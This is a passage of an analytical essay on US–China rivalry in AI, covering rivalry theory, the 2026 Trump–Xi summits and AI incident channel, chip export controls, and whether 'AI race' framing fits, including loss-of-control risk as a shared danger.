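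Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, applied the idea to the United States and China. They describe Chinese ambitions as hostile to American interests in several areas and do not think the rivalry is a misunderstanding. Still, they recommend that the United States reject absolute versions of victory and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. They also want more reliable communication between senior officials, better procedures for handling crises, limits on cyber competition, and a mutual promise not to develop technologies that would threaten the other's nuclear deterrent. In science and technology, they recommend that both countries manage the worst dangers together and step back from the most extreme efforts to undermine each other's progress.

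That last recommendation conflicts directly with at least the stronger forms of preclusion. It would not necessarily rule out every chip control, because Mazarr and colleagues regard firmness and reassurance as parts of one strategy. They distinguish protecting a specific military advantage from trying to stop the other country from advancing at all. But restricting the same chip can serve both purposes, so Chinese officials may not believe an American assurance about which one Washington intends.

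RAND has since withdrawn the 2025 study, giving no explanation on its page for the report beyond "further review". The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy* reports that the withdrawal came within a couple of days of publication. The withdrawal does not show that the argument is wrong, but the recommendations cannot be taken as RAND's current position.

Beckley (2023), in *Delusions of Détente*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that the rivalry is unlikely to wind down without a significant shift in the balance of power, because the two governments want incompatible international orders. China wants great powers to dominate their own regions, while the United States wants to protect smaller states from that domination. He also argues that neither side can credibly reassure the other without giving up some of its ability to hold the other to account. In AI, for example, if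 Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for a promise about military AI, China could stockpile the chips and then break the promise, and the United States would have lost its means of punishing the breach.

Beckley accepts some diplomacy. He thinks that Chinese power may mellow in the medium term, and that the United States should deter aggression and avoid concessions until then. Larison (2023), in *Rivalry Is a (Bad) Choice*, replies that governments convince themselves they must oppose each other when they could change course without sacrificing core interests. Another critique, The Strategist's *China and America are not destined for war* (2023), calls "enduring rivalry" a misleading term because the relationship has gone through so many phases since the Communists took power.

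The historical record supports neither side completely. The 76 de-escalations show that rivalries often end without one side losing its capacity to compete, so Beckley's claim would be too strong as a general rule. But his argument needs only a shift in the balance of power, and something like this preceded the thaw of 1972, when Soviet strength was growing and Vietnam had weakened the United States. His argument about reassurance is more convincing than the other side's, because irreversible concessions are a dangerous way to test a rival's intentions. That is a reason to begin with reversible ones, such as the moves of 1969.

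### The summits of 2026

In April 2026 Echevarria wrote that none of America's rivals seemed inclined to de-escalate. Over the following seven months Trump and Xi met three times. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit*, their May meeting in Beijing produced few concrete results, but both governments endorsed the goal of "constructive strategic stability". The phrase is close to the language of Mazarr and colleagues, but it commits neither government to anything in particular.

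At the September summit in Washington, the two governments went further and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also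 reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) leaves the scope uncertain, because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major military actions. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the first version but comply with the second. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so even the narrower version would cover more than before. Neither version includes a way for one country to check that the other is complying.

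Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week. The Commerce Department filed the new rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the existing limits by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned customers.

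Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Members of Congress want tougher limits still, and they have a clear incentive to outbid the administration. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes proposals that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, which would make it harder for any president to offer looser controls in a negotiation.

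Whether all this amounts to de-escalation depends on which account of rivalry is used. Researchers who count disputes would ignore the summits and wait more than a decade to see whether the two militaries stopped confronting each other. Bennett would want evidence that the governments had settled their main issues, but they have not settled the disputes over Taiwan or who leads in East Asia. The chip rule is strong evidence by Echevarria's definition that the rivalry continues, because its purpose is to limit what China can build.

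The model of Rasler and colleagues supports a more mixed conclusion. There has been some reciprocity, and repeated meetings could reinforce it. The invasion of Cambodia showed that a hostile measure partway through need not end the process. But the earlier steps are missing. No shock comparable to the border fighting of 1969 has made either government reconsider who its main enemy is, and Bessent himself defended the American lead in AI as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. Under this model, the reciprocal gestures of 2026 seem to have come without the change in expectations that should precede them, and such gestures are easy to reverse.

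Mazarr and colleagues would have the most reason to be encouraged, since they never expected the rivalry to end. The incident channel and the military communications closely match their recommendations, but the agreements fall well short of their full list, which includes limits on cyber operations and explicit acceptance of each other's nuclear deterrents. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports an agreement on nuclear risks at a three-way meeting during the November trip, but agreeing to reduce nuclear risks is not the same as accepting each other's deterrents.

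The incident channel is worth having under any of these accounts, because it requires little of either side and gives up no leverage. Its value will depend on whether both sides answer when relations are bad. Mazarr and colleagues note that Beijing tends to cut military communications during crises, which is when they are most useful. A channel that stayed open through a confrontation over Taiwan would be much better evidence of a changed relationship than anything the leaders said in 2026.

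A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The two sides have put off decisions on their tariff truce, and on proposed tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports from each country, until then. A trade deal would be a further sign of reciprocity, but a published text of the agreement on military AI would reveal more about the rivalry, because it would show which weapons each government is willing to limit.

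## Where the rivalry frame misdescribes AI competition

Rivalry theory studies the acts of governments, such as chip rules and summits. But much of what people call the AI race is companies competing for customers, engineers and investment in a technology with mostly civilian uses. Before applying the theory to a claim about AI, it helps to check who is competing, whether both sides want the same thing, whether the technology works like a weapon, whether one side's loss is the other's gain, and how many past rivalries looked like this one. A failed check usually shrinks the part of the competition that the frame covers, but rarely rules out the frame altogether.

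### Who is competing

The datasets cover only states, but the companies that build the most capable AI models also race one another. In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is among American companies, which point to China to justify it. AGI here means AI that at least matches people on most cognitive tasks.

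Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*) that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), whose author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a longer study, traces who spread the story of an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests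 would let China take the lead. Companies also use the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Politicians in both parties have taken up the language. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a congressional commission had already proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI.

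None of this shows that the claim is false. A company can profit from a warning that is also correct, and China's State Council did contribute to the American alarm when it published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Thompson's coders follow what the people in charge of foreign policy believe, so the origin of those beliefs matters little to them. Companies enter the rivalry when they change those people's views or carry out their policies. A Commerce Department decision about who may buy Nvidia's chips is a move in the rivalry, but OpenAI releasing a new model before Anthropic is not.

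### Whether China is running the same race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not find that China, at least in public, talks or acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

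Chinese policy documents support the view that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, concentrates on spreading the technology through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to do. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures cited in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?"), a 2025 study by Cai, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai.

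Some evidence, however, does suggest Chinese ambition. Amadori and colleagues cite the Chinese government's commitment of one trillion yuan to AI and robotics, and a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is the company's primary objective. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. China's armed forces are also preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare".

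Most of China's ambitions in AI are for something other than superintelligence. The AI companies are the exception, and Beijing could adopt their goal later. It could also decide that it does not need to reach superintelligence first. The Lowy Institute suggests that Chinese laboratories could follow closely if American ones got there. A government that expected this would have little reason to announce a race, and perhaps little reason to take part in one.

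Defenders of the rivalry frame can reasonably reply that a strategic rivalry requires two states to fear each other but not to want the same thing. Chinese generals can worry about American targeting software, and American generals about Chinese drones, whether or not China wants AGI. The difference in goals does weaken a narrower inference, the one that appears most often in arguments against regulation, that China will reach superintelligence first if the United States slows down. That inference depends on China's goals and speed, and the existence of a rivalry does not establish either.

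### Whether AI works like a weapon

AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that many industries can use for different purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this literature tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include one in military applications. The studies of arms races and war therefore apply at most to military competition in AI.

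The military seems to be a small part of American AI, at least by spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was about $1.8 billion, according to Transformer, while private investment in American AI that year was roughly sixty times larger.

The best reason to distrust this calculation comes from Cai. Software for logistics or medical imaging can easily be adapted for reconnaissance and target identification, so no government can convincingly describe its AI as purely civilian. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, used commercial-style image analysis to raise the number of targets identified from about 30 an hour to 80. If a rival fears any technology that could become a weapon, using the military budget to measure that fear will underestimate it.

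Cai is probably right about the fear, but that does not mean the arms-race findings apply. Steel also went into battleships, but researchers looked for arms races in military build-ups, not steel output. Nobody has tested whether rivals with fast-growing dual-use industries fight more often. Until somebody does, the findings are safest to apply to things like autonomous weapons and targeting systems.

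Other models may suit the rest of AI better. Hatz describes one by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fears of an arms race with the first-mover advantage of a patent race. In that model, competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Barnhart's work on the space race emphasizes prestige, which fits a positional rivalry fairly well.

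### A loss that both sides would share

Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose it. The race could also cause a war, because it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and would make the balance of power harder to judge. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win, or fearing that the other was about to pull decisively ahead. These two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that humans could lose control of the AI, whichever country built it.

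They argue that racing makes a loss of control over AI more likely because it leaves less time for research on alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and rewards whoever is least careful. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

A rivalry over rank is close to zero-sum, since one side can rise only if the other falls. Loss of control over AI is different because it leaves both sides worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the American chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance that everyone loses control by two. If losing control is no worse than losing to China, racing is clearly better. But if the drop from defeat to loss of control is more than five times as large as the drop from victory to defeat, racing is a mistake (10 ÷ 2 = 5). And if China responds by racing too, the United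 States may lose its ten-point gain and still face the two-point increase in risk.

A zero-sum reading leaves out the second drop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War preferred death to communism.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the reverse, that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. The second assumption seems especially weak to me, because a government that had sacrificed a great deal to get ahead would be under pressure to stay ahead.

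Rivals have cooperated on shared dangers before, so such dangers do not make the rivalry frame useless. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues see alignment research as a similar case, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. But research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, cited by Hatz, weakens the comparison. It found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Methods for controlling an advanced model could easily be among these more complex technologies. They might also make the model more useful, which would give each government a reason not to share them.

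### How few past rivalries resemble this one

The average risk of war calculated earlier, about 1.1 percent a year, comes from rivalries since 1816. No pair of rivals was nuclear-armed before the Soviet test of 1949, and the nuclear-armed pairs that followed, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, mostly traded little with each other. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 but had no nuclear weapons.

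India and China may be the closest match to the United States and China. Both have had nuclear weapons since at least 1998, they trade heavily, and their soldiers have died in border clashes without a war following. Adding their 28 years to the 30 years of the current US–China rivalry gives 58 years without a war. A standard rule of thumb says that when an event has not happened in *n* years, its true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*:

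3 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.052, or about 5 percent a year

That is more than four times the historical average, and the true rate could equally be close to zero. The years are also not really independent, so even this range is too narrow. The most similar cases are consistent with nearly any sensible forecast.

Any pair of states is unique if described in enough detail, but nuclear weapons and trade are relevant differences because there are good reasons to think that both affect the decision to fight. Neither determines whether states go to war, however. India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Trade increases the economic losses from war, but it also gives each side something to cut off. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* suggests that a China cornered by technology controls would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.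 A forecaster can still start from the average, but should give it a much wider range and not report it to a decimal place.

### What power transition theory explains better

Power transition theory holds that major wars become more likely when a rising state approaches the strength of the dominant one. Graham Allison popularized a version of it as the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, note that Chan and Hanania both found flaws in how Allison selected his cases.

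The theory is better than rivalry research at explaining why AI might make a particular moment dangerous. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might prefer to act before that happened. The theory is worse at explaining why particular states become enemies. China was far weaker than the United States in 1950, yet the two fought in Korea, whereas the United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war.

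Its prediction for AI also depends heavily on how one measures power. Cai cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent, which is far from parity. But Asia Society cites a tracker on which China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies, and by that measure the transition has largely happened.

Cai argues that AI strengthens the trap in some ways and weakens it in others. AI could compress a shift in power from decades into years, and because outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do, each government may assume the worst. Americans fear that China will overtake them, while Chinese officials fear that export controls will keep their country permanently in second place. Cai lists shared supply chains, dangers that neither state can handle alone, and an international community of researchers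 and open-source developers as factors that weaken the trap. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", in which competition continues but mutual dependence limits how far it can go.

This describes the chip trade well, and it explains why two governments that fear each other still buy so much from each other, which both Western theories tend to leave out. I am less convinced that the limits will last. Cai recommends that China develop its own chips and models to reduce its dependence, and Washington has similar plans for its supply chains. If mutual dependence restrains the rivals, both are working to remove that restraint. The open-source developers may well stay on good terms, but they don't make military decisions such as whether to blockade an island.

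### Whether the label creates the rivalry

Many critics of the AI race narrative argue that calling the relationship a rivalry helps make it one. If rivalry is defined by leaders' perceptions, this is partly true by definition, because a label that changes how leaders see the other state can also change whether the two states count as rivals.

Critics of the rivalry label also argue that it makes the conflict worse. American officials who accept the label plan for the worst and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials interpret the restrictions as containment and respond by building substitutes and looking for leverage. Americans then cite that response as proof that they were right. Rhodium Group describes this kind of cycle as a "snowball effect", and Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, published an essay warning that talk of a race is pushing the two countries further into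 a cycle of mistrust. In their review of 62 academic publications, He and Heeks found critics who think that each country's treatment of AI as a security matter reinforces the other's.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns actions rather than labels. China would have had good reason to build its own chips after losing access to American ones even if Washington had called it a partner. The rivalry label has also had little clear effect so far. Rendall and colleagues believe the race story has taken hold in Washington and could goad China into racing, but they find that China has not clearly started. Perhaps the effect is slow, or perhaps Chinese leaders care more about export rules than slogans. Years of race talk also did not prevent the AI agreements of 2026.

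A better test would be whether Chinese policy changed after American rhetoric hardened but before any new restriction took effect. Transformer reports one incident that comes close. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that opened with a declaration of a race for global dominance, while the American analyst Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics predict this effect, but one remark at one meeting does not show that any Chinese policy changed.
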